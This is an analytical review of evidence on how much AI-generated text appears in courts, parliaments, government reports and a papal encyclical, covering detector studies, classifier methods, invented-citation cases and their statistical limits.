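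Word counts can't show how much of a word's rise comes from AI assistance and how much from people using it more themselves, because less AI assistance combined with a higher human rate can produce the same count. Extending the earlier trend gives the human rate only if that trend would have continued in a straight line. New expressions usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then quickly. A straight line drawn from the slow part would underestimate later human use, and the gap would be mistaken for AI use. Anderson and colleagues compare the favoured words to "touch base" and "awesome", which caught on in the mid-2000s without chatbots.

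Some changes began before chatbots arrived. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction and found that, on most measures, the writing was already changing slowly. Since the 1980s, use of the passive voice has almost halved and authors' references to themselves have doubled. Someone comparing only 2021 with 2026 could easily attribute part of that to ChatGPT. But *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026), which covers millions of arXiv abstracts from 2010 to 2025, found a sharp increase from 2023 in how quickly the most common words change rank. A slow trend can't easily explain that break, though a mixture of people pasting chatbot text and learning from it could.

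Other kinds of data could help show whether people have picked up chatbots' vocabulary or are using chatbots to draft. Drafts or an edit history can show whether a paragraph was added all at once or written sentence by sentence, although a clerk who retypes a chatbot's answer will appear to have written it. Unscripted speech largely rules out pasting. For judges, the obvious source is hearing transcripts, which record them speaking off the cuff about the same subjects. If a judge starts using "underscores" often in written opinions but not in questions from the bench, drafting help is the likelier cause.

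Writers known not to use AI would be the most useful group to study, because any change in their vocabulary since 2022 must come either from learning words from LLM text or from an older trend. To find them, researchers must trust self-reports or use texts written under supervision, such as handwritten exams. To tell learning from an older trend, they would also need to know how much LLM text each person had read. Anderson and colleagues say this would take a long-term study of individual speakers, and that such evidence would be extremely difficult to get.

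### "I rise to speak"

A dispute in the British Parliament shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches* reports that in September 2025 the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat told the Commons that Labour MPs were reading out speeches written by ChatGPT. He gave the opening "I rise to speak" as proof, calling it "an Americanism that we don't use".

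The phrase had certainly become more common. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* gives counts for both Houses from Hansard, the official record. Members used it 227 times in the first eight months of 2023, 131 times in the same months of 2024 and 601 times in 2025. The 2024 figure is a poor baseline because Parliament was closed for part of that period for a general election. The 2025 count is 2.6 times the 2023 count.

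Tom Tugendhat was wrong that British members don't use the phrase "I rise to speak". According to Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches*, the phrase was first used in the House of Commons almost 200 years ago, and members used it 227 times in eight months. Tugendhat added to that total by saying it three times in a row.

ChatGPT is still a plausible cause. The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that many MPs draft speeches with such tools, and that ChatGPT tends to begin parliamentary speeches with this phrase. He and his staff listen for it in a game they call "ChatGPT Bingo". Because Reader works among MPs, his account is better evidence that they use these tools than the phrase itself, though he gives no numbers.

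Imitation could have produced the same increase. Half the members were new after the July 2024 election (Hansard Society, *Who will be the stars of the new Parliament?*, 2024), and newcomers learn how to open a speech by listening to others. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society raised this possibility in a podcast episode, *Is Parliament at the root of the country's problems?* (2025). The timing fits only loosely. DESIblitz (2025) reports 231 uses of the phrase in the whole of 2024. If that count is comparable with the PoliticsHome figures, members used the phrase only about 100 times in the last four months of 2024, when the newcomers were already sitting. The big jump came in 2025, which would fit either a habit that spread slowly or a tool that offices were slow to adopt.

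Shared scripts are another possible explanation. Smith (2026), in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* ("digital asbestos" is his term for generative AI), points out that Canadian MPs rely heavily on talking points from their leaders' offices and on speeches written by civil servants. If British parties also hand out scripts, one staff member fond of the phrase could put it into dozens of MPs' speeches, with or without a chatbot. The Hansard Society has also found that more backbenchers now speak in debates, each for a shorter time, so there are more openings to count. But that change took about 15 years, so it can't explain much of a jump within two.

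Even if AI caused the entire increase since 2023, it would account for only 374 of the 601 uses (62%), so treating the phrase as proof of AI authorship would be wrong more than a third of the time. DESIblitz reported on a Pimlico Journal analysis that also counted words such as "underscores" and "bustling". DESIblitz concedes that none of the speeches it quotes is definitive proof of AI authorship.

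Researchers could use existing records to help determine whether ChatGPT or imitation better explains the phrase's spread. They could count the phrase per speech instead of per year, and compare new members with those who sat before 2022. ChatGPT would be the better explanation if longer-serving members who had never used the phrase took it up in 2025, and other LLM markers appeared in the same speeches. Imitation would be the better explanation if the phrase spread mainly among newcomers who sit together, and the rest of their vocabulary stayed the same.

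## What has been found in courts

Researchers have measured AI text best in complaints, the filings that open lawsuits. They know less about how judges and clerks use AI, and almost nothing about how much AI text ends up in judgments.

### Filings

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran Pangram on 1,600 complaints from US federal civil courts. For each complaint, they picked a random day and a random case from that day, took the first document in the case file, and removed the header that the court's software adds. They flagged a complaint if Pangram gave any positive result, so a flagged complaint may be mostly human writing.

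| Year | Complaints tested | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 800 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 200 | 21 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | 200 | 36 | 18.0% |

With 200 complaints a year, the 18% could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%. False positives can't explain the rise, because one flag in 800 older complaints suggests a false positive rate below about 0.6%, or roughly one complaint in 200. The older complaints also test Pangram on legal prose, which the general tests of detectors didn't include. Nobody has measured how many AI-assisted complaints Pangram misses. If it misses a fifth, the true share for 2026 is about 22%.

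The 18% figure covers civil complaints filed with or without a lawyer, except those from prisoners, although most of the paper is about people who sue without a lawyer. The sample leans towards lawyers' cases because the archive depends on uploads from users of a browser extension, who are disproportionately attorneys, journalists and legal researchers. Shah and Levy therefore consider 18% a lower bound if people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do. That seems likely, but the archive holds too few complaints from people without lawyers to test it separately.

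Other court records are consistent with this. For about twenty years, people without lawyers brought or defended around 11% of federal civil cases, excluding those involving prisoners. The share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. It rose in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of the facts, and hardly changed in areas such as patents. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, because everyone gained access to chatbots at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison.

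Judges now have more to read in each case. By mid-2025, cases involving someone without a lawyer averaged 23.3 entries in the court's record in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. The average for cases with lawyers on both sides rose from 18.2 to 22.5. Yet cases took no longer to finish, and judges dismissed a similar share of those involving people without lawyers, 63% compared with 60% before.

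Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counts at least 13 New York state cases in a year in which judges had to deal with fake citations, fake quotations or other false information in filings. Six of the cases involved people without lawyers, not all of whom admitted using AI.

Judges often rely on the opposing side to catch AI errors in filings. One federal judge, who has 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time, told Jaitley and colleagues that invented cases would probably go unnoticed unless opposing counsel pointed them out. This safeguard is weaker when both sides file such errors. Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* describes a Mississippi case in which both parties filed briefs with AI-created errors, and the judge removed all four attorneys.

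### Inside chambers

More than 60% of the federal judges who answered the survey by Jaitley and colleagues had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most widely used were Westlaw's AI research tools (38.4%) and ChatGPT (28.6%). Judges used AI mainly for research and rarely for drafting, but five said they used it to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions".

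Fifteen judges reported using particular AI tools but said two questions later that they didn't use AI in their work. Some may have thought that occasional use didn't count.

The low response rate leaves wide uncertainty about how many federal judges use AI. Of the 502 judges in the sample, 69 reported some AI use and 390 didn't reply, so the share who had used it could be anywhere from 14%, if none of those 390 had, to 91%, if all of them had. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, but it covers only chance in drawing the sample and is valid only if the judges who replied resemble those who didn't.

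Differences in response rates between types of judge seem to matter less. A third of bankruptcy judges and an eighth of appeals judges replied, but weighting the responses by the actual number of judges of each type leaves weekly or daily use at about 22%. But only six appeals judges replied, so the survey is almost useless for studying the appeals courts, whose opinions bind the lower courts.

Judges also had a reason to understate their use of AI. Jaitley and colleagues sent the survey in December 2025, about six weeks after two federal judges publicly acknowledged AI errors in their courts' orders. One respondent wrote that publishing an opinion with made-up citations would be grounds to consider resigning.

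The answers about clerks and other staff are even less reliable, because judges answered on their behalf. Several judges said they didn't know whether or how their staff used AI. Of the judges who answered a question about office policy, 20.4% formally prohibited AI and 24.1% had no official policy.

Some comments describe AI influence that a detector would be unlikely to find. One judge doesn't use AI but gets research from a spouse who does. Another heard from a colleague that an AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified.

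### Errors that reached the public record

Two cases from 2025 are the clearest evidence that AI output has entered federal rulings. According to PYMNTS, two judges acknowledged that staff had used AI tools to help draft orders later found to contain errors. Julien Neals in New Jersey blamed an intern, and Henry Wingate in Mississippi said a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity as a drafting assistant.

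A lawyer for the company being sued in Neals's court wrote to point out false quotations and misdescribed cases, and Neals withdrew the opinion. In Wingate's case, lawyers for Mississippi questioned an order that temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in education. The order named people who weren't parties to the lawsuit and quoted words that weren't in the law, and Wingate replaced it. This happened in July, but the judges didn't publicly explain the role of AI until October, in letters to Senator Grassley. Both wrote that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

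The cases came to light because the AI output was wrong, a party had a reason to check it, and that party had a lawyer who could. An accurate paragraph from the same tools would have passed unnoticed, so the number of known cases is a poor measure of how often chambers draft with AI. Mistakes are also less likely to surface when the losing party has no lawyer, and people without lawyers now take part in about one federal civil case in six. *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, notes that judges in Canada and other countries have also put fictitious AI-generated references into their decisions.

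It isn't clear whether the federal courts' guidance allows drafting with AI. Shah and Levy write that it prohibits judges from using AI to draft opinions. Bloomberg Law reports that the courts declined to share the guidance, and quotes Neals as writing in a letter that it allows "the use of and experimentation with AI tools". Both descriptions could be accurate if the guidance permits research but forbids drafting.

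### The Oklahoma opinion

In May 2026 a claim spread on X that AI had written part of a federal court opinion. The claim rested on the opinion's style rather than on errors in it. Golub (2026) wrote in *A federal court opinion that was about half AI-composed* that a magistrate judge in eastern Oklahoma had issued the opinion the week before, but named no case, detector or method. (Magistrate judges are federal judges whom the district judges appoint to handle part of the court's work.)

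The most likely match is an order of 13 May that stopped the city of Henryetta from prosecuting Native Americans for conduct on the Muscogee (Creek) reservation. Moore (2026) reported on the ruling in *City of Henryetta ordered to stop prosecutions of Native Americans* but did not mention AI. The dates fit only loosely, since Golub wrote "last week" in a post that was already circulating on 16 May. No reliable report seems to have confirmed the claim about AI for this order or any other from that court.

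If the "half AI-composed" figure came from a detector, the flagged half could include paragraphs that an assistant only polished, or passages that the judge took from the tribe's or the city's filings. The detector could also have flagged the text by mistake, especially if someone found the opinion by scanning thousands. But a false result for half of a document should be rarer than the 1 in 800 rate that Shah and Levy found for complaints with any flagged text.

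The Henryetta ruling contains a phrase that many readers would associate with chatbots: "This injunction draws no new line. It enforces the one Congress already drew." But Law360's *Muscogee (Creek) Nation v. Henryetta, City of et al* quotes a November 2025 decision in the same case that uses almost the same image, a boundary "marked long before the dispute arose" that Congress hadn't moved. The judge may like the metaphor, or the chambers may have reused its own wording or used an assistant both times. Comparing the order with the judge's writing from before ChatGPT would help distinguish these explanations.

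### No systematic study of judgments

Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of AI text in judgments in any country. The closest is an informal analysis that J.-S. Denain of Epoch AI posted on X in March 2026. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) mentions that the analysis covered federal court opinions from CourtListener, the archive that Shah and Levy used, but gives no figures for those opinions.

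Researchers could use Shah and Levy's method on opinions, but they would need a larger sample. Suppose clerks used an assistant to draft 3% of a year's opinions and the detector caught 80% of those. A sample of 200 opinions would then produce about five flags, consistent with a true share anywhere from 1% to 7%. A sample of 2,000 would produce about 48 flags and narrow the range to roughly 2% to 4%. These ranges assume that false flags are negligible and that the opinions come from many different judges.

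No one has yet measured how AI use differs between filings and judgments. The finding that 18% of complaints contain AI text does not show that 18% of judgments do. Many people who file complaints have no training in legal writing and save a great deal of effort by using a chatbot, while judges have clerks, old opinions to copy from and a reputation to protect.

### Could AI-assisted judgments narrow the law?

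Even error-free AI drafting might change the law if many judges used the same few models. According to the Slaw column, a judge who asks an assistant to summarise the facts or the law gradually becomes an editor of machine-generated text. The column cites a study in which LLMs from different companies kept using the same few arguments in essays, while people's arguments varied more. In another set of studies, human-written essays collectively had two to eight times as much creative content as AI essays, and changing the prompts or the model's settings didn't remove the difference.

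In common-law countries such as Canada and the United States, judges develop much of the law case by case. Two judges may reach the same result for different reasons, and a later court can choose which reasoning to follow. If most judges start from the same AI draft, later courts will have fewer lines of reasoning to choose from. The columnist quotes a senior English judge who warned of a "gradual drift" towards standardised summaries and eventually standardised outcomes.

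The essay studies are weak evidence about judgments because they compared people with LLMs rather than testing what happens when a judge edits an LLM's draft. Judges also hear arguments from opposing sides, which should bring in ideas the draft missed. This will help less if both sides' lawyers get their arguments from the same models.

*Judge AI* (2026) describes a test closer to a judge's work, in which an LLM received nearly the same materials and instructions as human judges had in earlier experiments. The LLM followed precedent more faithfully than the judges, and its decisions closely matched those of a group of students. If judges adopted an LLM's recommendations, they might therefore depart from precedent less often, which could make rulings more predictable but slow the development of the law. The researchers don't say which is better, because that depends on an old dispute about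 how strictly judges should follow rules. The LLM decided alone, so the experiment didn't measure how much it would sway a judge who had already read the case.

Courts standardised their prose long before AI, through templates, copied passages and clerks' drafts. The Slaw columnist accepts that some conformity is good, and mentions a dissertation by the Canadian lawyer Jon Khan that argues for more standardisation in written judgments. One judge in the federal survey would like AI to produce "skeleton drafts" from the office's existing templates. An assistant used that way might not make routine orders any more alike than they already are.

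Templates are a good precedent for using LLMs to draft routine orders, but a poor one for using them in contested reasoning. A court chooses its own template, and anyone there can read it and propose a change. An LLM's tendencies come from its training data and its developer's choices, and a judge may not know what they are. The columnist cites a study in which ChatGPT wrote over 140,000 legal memos and systematically recommended prosecution, even when the evidence was minimal or the prompt asked for the defence's perspective. A judge who relied on such a memo could pick up that bias without choosing to.

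The comparison with clerks is even weaker. Courts can function when judges sign opinions that clerks wrote. But clerks come from different backgrounds and most leave after a year or so, which fits the varied style that Rosenthal and Yoon found in Justice Kennedy's opinions. A few widely used models could reduce the variety that thousands of clerks probably add to the courts as a whole.

Research tools could narrow the range of cases that shape the law even if no judge drafts with AI. If hundreds of chambers put similar questions to the same Westlaw tool and read only the first few cases it returns, those cases will gain influence and others will lose it. Ordinary search engines can also have this effect because they rank their results. An AI summary may strengthen it by giving clerks less reason to look further down the list.

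Steph Swierenga, a reader who commented on the Slaw column, suggested comparing judgments from before and after AI drafting began to see whether judges now cite a smaller pool of cases and whether decisions in comparable cases have become more alike in wording and structure. Researchers could do this with public records, but changes in the courts' workload could skew the results. Cases without lawyers have increased most in areas of law where standard forms are common, so judgments could become more alike even if no judge used AI. Lawyers' use of AI could also narrow the pool of citations, since judges often cite cases from the parties' briefs. Researchers would therefore need to compare judgments within a single type of case and count the cases cited in the briefs separately from those the judges found on their own.

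## What has been found in parliaments and governments

Unlike courts, parliaments have been studied systematically. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, looked for AI text in 4,209 written statements to the UK Parliament and 13,565 motions in the Swedish Riksdag. They found a rise in AI text in both, though the British evidence is weaker than it first looks.

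The two collections come from different kinds of authors. A Swedish motion is a proposal from one or more members of parliament. A British written statement is normally a minister's announcement, and civil servants probably draft most of them. The British results are therefore better evidence about government departments than about MPs.

### A classifier that anyone can inspect

Suvanto and colleagues chose a linear classifier, whose verdicts a reader can trace to particular words. Its features are single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Each feature $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which is positive if LLMs favour it and negative if people do. The classifier adds up the weights of the features it finds in a text:

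$$s=\alpha+\sum_{i=1}^{V}w_i f_i.$$

Here $V$ is the number of features, $f_i$ measures how much the text uses feature $i$, and $\alpha$ is a constant (in earlier formulas it was the false positive rate). If $s$ is zero or more, the classifier labels the text as LLM-generated.

To find the weights, the researchers needed human and LLM texts on the same subjects. For each country, they took 200 texts from each year from 2014 to 2020, before politicians had chatbots. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite summarised each text, and an LLM wrote a full version from the summary alone, because the researchers assumed that a busy politician would start from a few key points. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions and half of the British ones used in training, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the other half. The researchers then split all the texts into paragraphs and kept those of at least 30 words.

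A feature's starting weight is $(c_1-c_0)/(c_1+c_0)$, where $c_1$ and $c_0$ are its counts in the LLM and human texts. A word that occurs 30 times in LLM text and 10 times in human text starts at 0.5. In each round of training, the program classifies all the training paragraphs, lowers the weights of features in human paragraphs it flagged as LLM text, and raises the weights of features in LLM paragraphs it missed.

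One LLM-written sentence, about Britain playing "an active and constructive role" in international discussions, scored 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK", which was more common in the human statements, lowered the score to 8.8. Several more substitutions, such as "allies" for "partners", lowered it to 2.9, which still pointed to LLM authorship. When asked to make the sentence sound more human, Gemini produced a much shorter version that scored just below zero. A single word associated with LLMs is also not enough to determine the result, since a human-written statement about whaling scored −11.8 despite containing "constructive", which counts strongly towards LLM authorship.

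On paragraphs held back from training, the classifier was right 95.0% of the time in English and 97.2% in Swedish. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of human-written paragraphs in English and 4.3% in Swedish. Those error rates are too high for checking a long text paragraph by paragraph. If errors were independent, a human-written English statement of ten paragraphs would have a 47% chance of at least one false flag.

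Suvanto and colleagues therefore ran two tests on the texts from 2021 onwards. In the first, they scored each text as a whole. Because the score is a sum, human-sounding passages offset AI-sounding ones, and the classifier flags a text only if AI-like wording prevails overall. In the second, they scored each paragraph separately and flagged a text if at least one of its paragraphs was flagged. To reduce false flags, they ignored paragraphs scoring between −5 and 5 in English, or between −7 and 7 in Swedish. This left 3.7% of the British texts and 2.1% of the Swedish ones without a label.

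| UK statements | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph | Swedish motions | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.4% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.5% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.7% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.4% | 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.1% | 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.1% | 2025–26 (to April) | 6.5% | 9.4% |
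| 2026 (to April) | 2.1% | 15.5% | | | |

The researchers also searched the texts for "ChatGPT", "Copilot", "language model" and similar terms, and read every text that contained one. None disclosed any use of an LLM.

Nearly all flags from the first period must be false, so the later paragraph figures need correcting. If the classifier detects every AI-assisted text, subtracting the expected false flags leaves about 13% of British statements in early 2026 and 8.5% of Swedish motions in 2025–26. It probably misses many, because it was trained on texts written entirely by an LLM, while real drafters often mix their own sentences with a chatbot's. If it detected only half of the AI-assisted texts, the true shares would be about 27% and 17%.

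The Swedish rise is hard to attribute to classifier error. In 2021–22 the classifier flagged only one whole motion, and even if its error rate had since grown tenfold, false flags would account for only 0.3 of the 6.5 percentage points. The whole-text test flagged more than two thirds as many Swedish motions as the paragraph test, which is consistent with members giving a chatbot a few points and filing the text it produced.

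A small group of keen users could have filed many of the flagged motions, so the share of Swedish members who work this way may not be one in fifteen. Members filed 28,519 motions over the five sessions, or about 16 a year for each of the 349 seats. The study also excluded motions of under 2,000 characters, which were more than half of the total.

In Britain the whole-text rate hardly changed until 2026. The collection averages about 66 statements a month, so the 2.1% for the first four months of 2026 probably comes from half a dozen statements. One department, or even one official, could have produced them all. The paragraph test flagged about seven times as many. This may be because civil servants use assistants for passages rather than whole announcements, or because more of the British paragraph flags are mistakes.

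### What an error rate from 2021 leaves open

The 13% estimate assumes that the classifier wrongly flagged human-written statements at the same rate in 2026 as in 2021. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody knows which of the 2026 statements people wrote unaided.

The British figures give some reason for doubt. The paragraph rate rose from 2.4% in 2021 to 3.5% in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only on 30 November 2022. That rise, from roughly 18 flagged statements to 27, may be chance. But if false flags had kept rising by the same amount each year, they would have reached 4.7% in 2023 and 5.8% in 2024, close to the 4.4% and 6.1% the study found. The paragraph results up to 2024 are therefore about what they would be if no department had used a chatbot and the classifier had become less accurate on newer human prose.

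This trend is weak evidence because it rests on only two points. Extended to 2026, it gives 8.2%, far below the 15.5% observed, so something else contributed to the rise that year. Using 8.2% as the false positive rate would lower the corrected estimate for 2026 from 13% to 8%.

The error rate might have grown for ordinary reasons. The classifier learned to recognise human writing from statements made between 2014 and 2020. Since then the governing party has changed, new ministers have brought new subjects, and officials may have picked up some chatbot vocabulary in their own writing. A department that started to prefer "United Kingdom" to "UK" could move a paragraph's score by nearly five points, almost the whole threshold for flagging English text. Longer statements would also produce more flags because they contain more paragraphs.

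The rise may also look too steep because all the LLM texts used to train the classifier came from recent models. Suvanto and colleagues acknowledge that using the models current in each year might have given somewhat different results. A classifier trained on GPT-5 mini's output may miss text written by the models that people used in 2023. Part of the jump in 2026 could then come from drafters switching to models that resemble those in the training data.

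A stricter threshold would reduce false flags. Suvanto and colleagues found that ignoring paragraphs scoring between −10 and 10 brought the false positive rate for the first period close to zero, while classifying about 94% of the Swedish texts and 82% of the British ones. They give the rates for later periods only at the looser thresholds. Rerunning every year at a threshold of 10 would take little effort, and the British rise would be much more convincing if it still appeared.

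### Press releases, journals and regulators

The United Nations study by Liang and colleagues covers an earlier period. It estimated that LLMs had written or substantially modified 3.1% of the text in country teams' press releases in the first quarter of 2023, 10.1% in the third quarter of 2023, and 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024.

These numbers are probably a few points too high, because the method overshot on every test blend by 2.5 to 3.2 points. Correcting the three estimates using those test results gives about 0.5%, 7% and 10.6%. The figure for early 2023 is therefore close to zero, but the growth after it is real. Liang and colleagues suggest treating their results as a lower bound, because the method misses LLM text that people have heavily edited. That error makes the estimates too low, by an unknown amount.

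Teams in Latin America and the Caribbean had the highest share, at about 20%, compared with 11 to 14% elsewhere. Translation into English might explain the gap, though the study didn't test this. Growth slowed everywhere after late 2023, either because the people willing to use chatbots were already using them or because newer models were harder to detect.

Atkinson and O'Bryan studied documents closer to rule-making than press releases, which aren't binding. They ran Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese government sources, with 2021 as the baseline. Pangram flagged almost nothing from that year, but by early 2026 four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. The study's percentages are average shares of text, so they don't show how many documents contain AI writing.

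In the American sources, signs of AI appeared in publications that don't directly make policy. *Military Review*, a US Army journal with essays by officers and researchers, averaged 10% in 2026. News items from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, averaged 8%, but that figure comes from only 13 documents and its margin of error includes zero. The study found no sign of AI in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules and notices, or in releases from the White House science office.

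The US results are weak evidence that regulators there write without AI. The 2026 sample contained 86 Federal Register documents, all of which mentioned AI or machine learning. Even if Pangram flagged none of them, AI text could appear in about 3.5% of such documents. The study also cut every document off at 50,000 characters, which removed the end of nearly a third of the Federal Register texts. The White House office supplied only five documents for 2026, too few to support any conclusion.

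In China, the Cyberspace Administration, which writes many of the country's rules on AI services, averaged 13%, and the science ministry averaged 11%. Atkinson and O'Bryan conclude that the Chinese signal is closer to policy work than the American one. But their sample from the Cyberspace Administration mixes binding rules with news and commentary from eleven parts of its website. One 2026 document that Pangram scored as entirely AI-generated is an essay praising a new policy on digital services for foreign visitors, and people may have written the policy itself. Little independent evidence exists of how well Pangram detects AI-generated text in Chinese, and the company helped fund the study.

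Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of statutes, treaties or diplomatic notes.

### Invented citations

Invented citations are a different kind of evidence because they can be found without a detector or a baseline. A librarian can open the journal and see that the paper isn't there. As with invented court cases, people seldom make such errors themselves. But a false reference shows only where that reference came from, and a person may have written the rest of the document.

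The cases are firmest where the drafter has admitted using AI. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a 237-page report for the Australian government as part of the government's effort to police the welfare system. A researcher found that the report cited nonexistent papers and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Deloitte acknowledged in a revised version that it had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models, and had to refund part of its $290,000 fee.

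In a Canadian case, Deloitte admitted to a narrower use of AI. Newfoundland and Labrador had paid it nearly $1.6 million for a 526-page plan to deal with the province's shortage of nurses and doctors. The Independent, a local news outlet, found that the plan cited papers that don't exist. One listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, as an author with six other people, only three of whom she had worked with. Deloitte told Paoli that it had used AI "to support a small number of research citations" and not to write the report. The false references don't show whether that is true, because they would look the same if AI had written the report.

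In both countries, Deloitte said that the corrections did not change its findings. This is harder to accept for the Canadian report because, according to the Independent, the made-up papers were used to support conclusions about cost-effectiveness. If those conclusions stayed the same without the papers, either other evidence already supported them or Deloitte had reached them before it had evidence.

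Strong indirect evidence suggests that the US government used AI to prepare its May 2025 *Make America Healthy Again* report on childhood disease. Reporters found that the report cited studies that didn't exist. Some of its reference links also contained a tag that OpenAI's software attaches to sources, which a person typing a link would have no reason to add. The White House blamed formatting problems. The tag is good evidence that someone copied those links from a chatbot, but it doesn't show who wrote the report's argument.

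*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five episodes of AI-generated text or citations appearing in official or quasi-official documents. South Africa's government was among those affected.

The case with the most direct legal consequences concerns American policy on teenage pregnancy. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services published new grant conditions for its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program. Applicants had to teach "body literacy", an approach meant to help young people understand how a healthy body works. Three grant holders and a sex-education organisation sued.

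One of their lawyers checked the seven articles that the funding notices cited on the subject and couldn't find five of them as cited. Two seemed to be invented. The other three had titles resembling those of real articles in different journals. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), the real articles didn't support the department's points. One was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with multiple partners, but the notice was making a point about adolescents' decisions.

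In its opinion of 19 August, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The court was drawing an inference from the pattern of errors. It did not find that anyone at the department had used AI, and its ruling did not require that finding.

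The false citations were on the point where the department most needed real evidence, because by statute one tier of the programme may only pay for copies of projects that rigorous evaluation has shown to work. The department conceded in its own notice that there was a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", and the plaintiffs gave evidence, which the government hadn't rebutted, that no suitable curriculum existed.

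The references were only one of several problems. The court also thought the conditions were probably too vague, at odds with the evidence on abstinence-only teaching, and an unacknowledged change in the department's policy. It would very likely have ruled the same way even if all seven references had been genuine. Judge Cooper temporarily blocked the new policy but declined to restore the cancelled grants at that stage (*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Georgetown Law's case tracker lists further filings up to 16 September.

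Like the errors found in court orders, these cases are poor evidence of how common AI drafting is. Statutes rarely cite research, so faulty references will mostly turn up in the reports and explanations behind a law. They will also disappear once drafters learn to check for them, even if drafters use AI just as much.

A researcher could gather more systematic evidence by looking up every reference in a ministry's reports. Doing the same for reports from before 2022 would show how often officials cited nonexistent papers without using a chatbot.

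### Legislators who said so

A few legislators have announced that they drafted bills with AI. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that Senator Barry Finegold wrote with ChatGPT's help in 2023 to demonstrate what ChatGPT could do. Finegold said he favoured people using it to write bills "as long as it's clear", and wanted its output watermarked.

In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance on stolen water meters. After it took effect, the councillor who proposed it revealed that ChatGPT had written the text. He said his colleagues would never have put it to a vote if they had known.

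His reason for keeping quiet suggests that declared cases are a poor sample of AI drafting. Legislators are more likely to disclose AI use when they want to draw attention to it, as Finegold did, than when they just want a bill to pass. Declared texts could still help researchers measure a detector's sensitivity, but two from 2023 aren't enough, and the models that produced them are long out of date.

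## The papal encyclical on AI and other religious texts

Nobody has admitted to using an AI assistant on *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), so the argument that someone did rests entirely on the published text. The encyclical runs to about 42,000 words and concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May and presented it at the Vatican ten days later. The guests included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude.

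The next day, the AI researcher Linch Zhang argued in *Claude, Author of the Humanitas* that Vatican officials had used AI, probably Claude, to write significant parts of the letter. The technology site The Verge covered the story almost immediately. Zhang offers several kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others.

### Dashes, "genuinely" and phrases in threes

The most quoted evidence is punctuation. Linch counted 127 em dashes (—) in the English text and none in four documents that Pope Francis issued between 2015 and 2024. Those four documents instead use the shorter en dash (–), between 12 and 46 times each, and Linch concedes in a footnote that a fair comparison should probably count both kinds.

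*Did an AI Write the Pope's AI Encyclical?* (2026), an independent re-test by Source Library, an online library of historical books, counts both kinds and adds earlier popes.

| Encyclical | Pope | Year | Dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Spe Salvi* | Benedict XVI | 2007 | 8.03 |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* | Leo XIV | 2026 | 3.14 |
| *Caritas in Veritate* | Benedict XVI | 2009 | 2.71 |
| *Fides et Ratio* | John Paul II | 1998 | 2.42 |
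| *Fratelli Tutti* | Francis | 2020 | 1.07 |
| *Dilexit Nos* | Francis | 2024 | 0.83 |
| *Laudato Si'* | Francis | 2015 | 0.61 |
| *Rerum Novarum* | Leo XIII | 1891 | 0.00 |

Leo XIV's letter has more dashes than all but one of the seven older texts. That isn't very surprising, because if the eight texts differed only by chance, any given one would rank in the top two a quarter of the time. The difference between 127 dashes and zero mostly reflects differences between Leo's staff and Francis's.

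Source Library also found frequent dashes in Leo's speeches and in the Italian version of the encyclical, and concludes that Leo or his circle likes them. This is plausible, but the speeches date from after chatbots arrived, so they can't show his earlier habits. Linch found one older sample, a 14-page chapter of Leo's 1987 doctoral thesis, and saw no em dashes in Leo's own prose. This is weak evidence against Source Library's explanation, because the chapter is 39 years old and Leo may write differently now, and it is even weaker evidence of how his drafters write.

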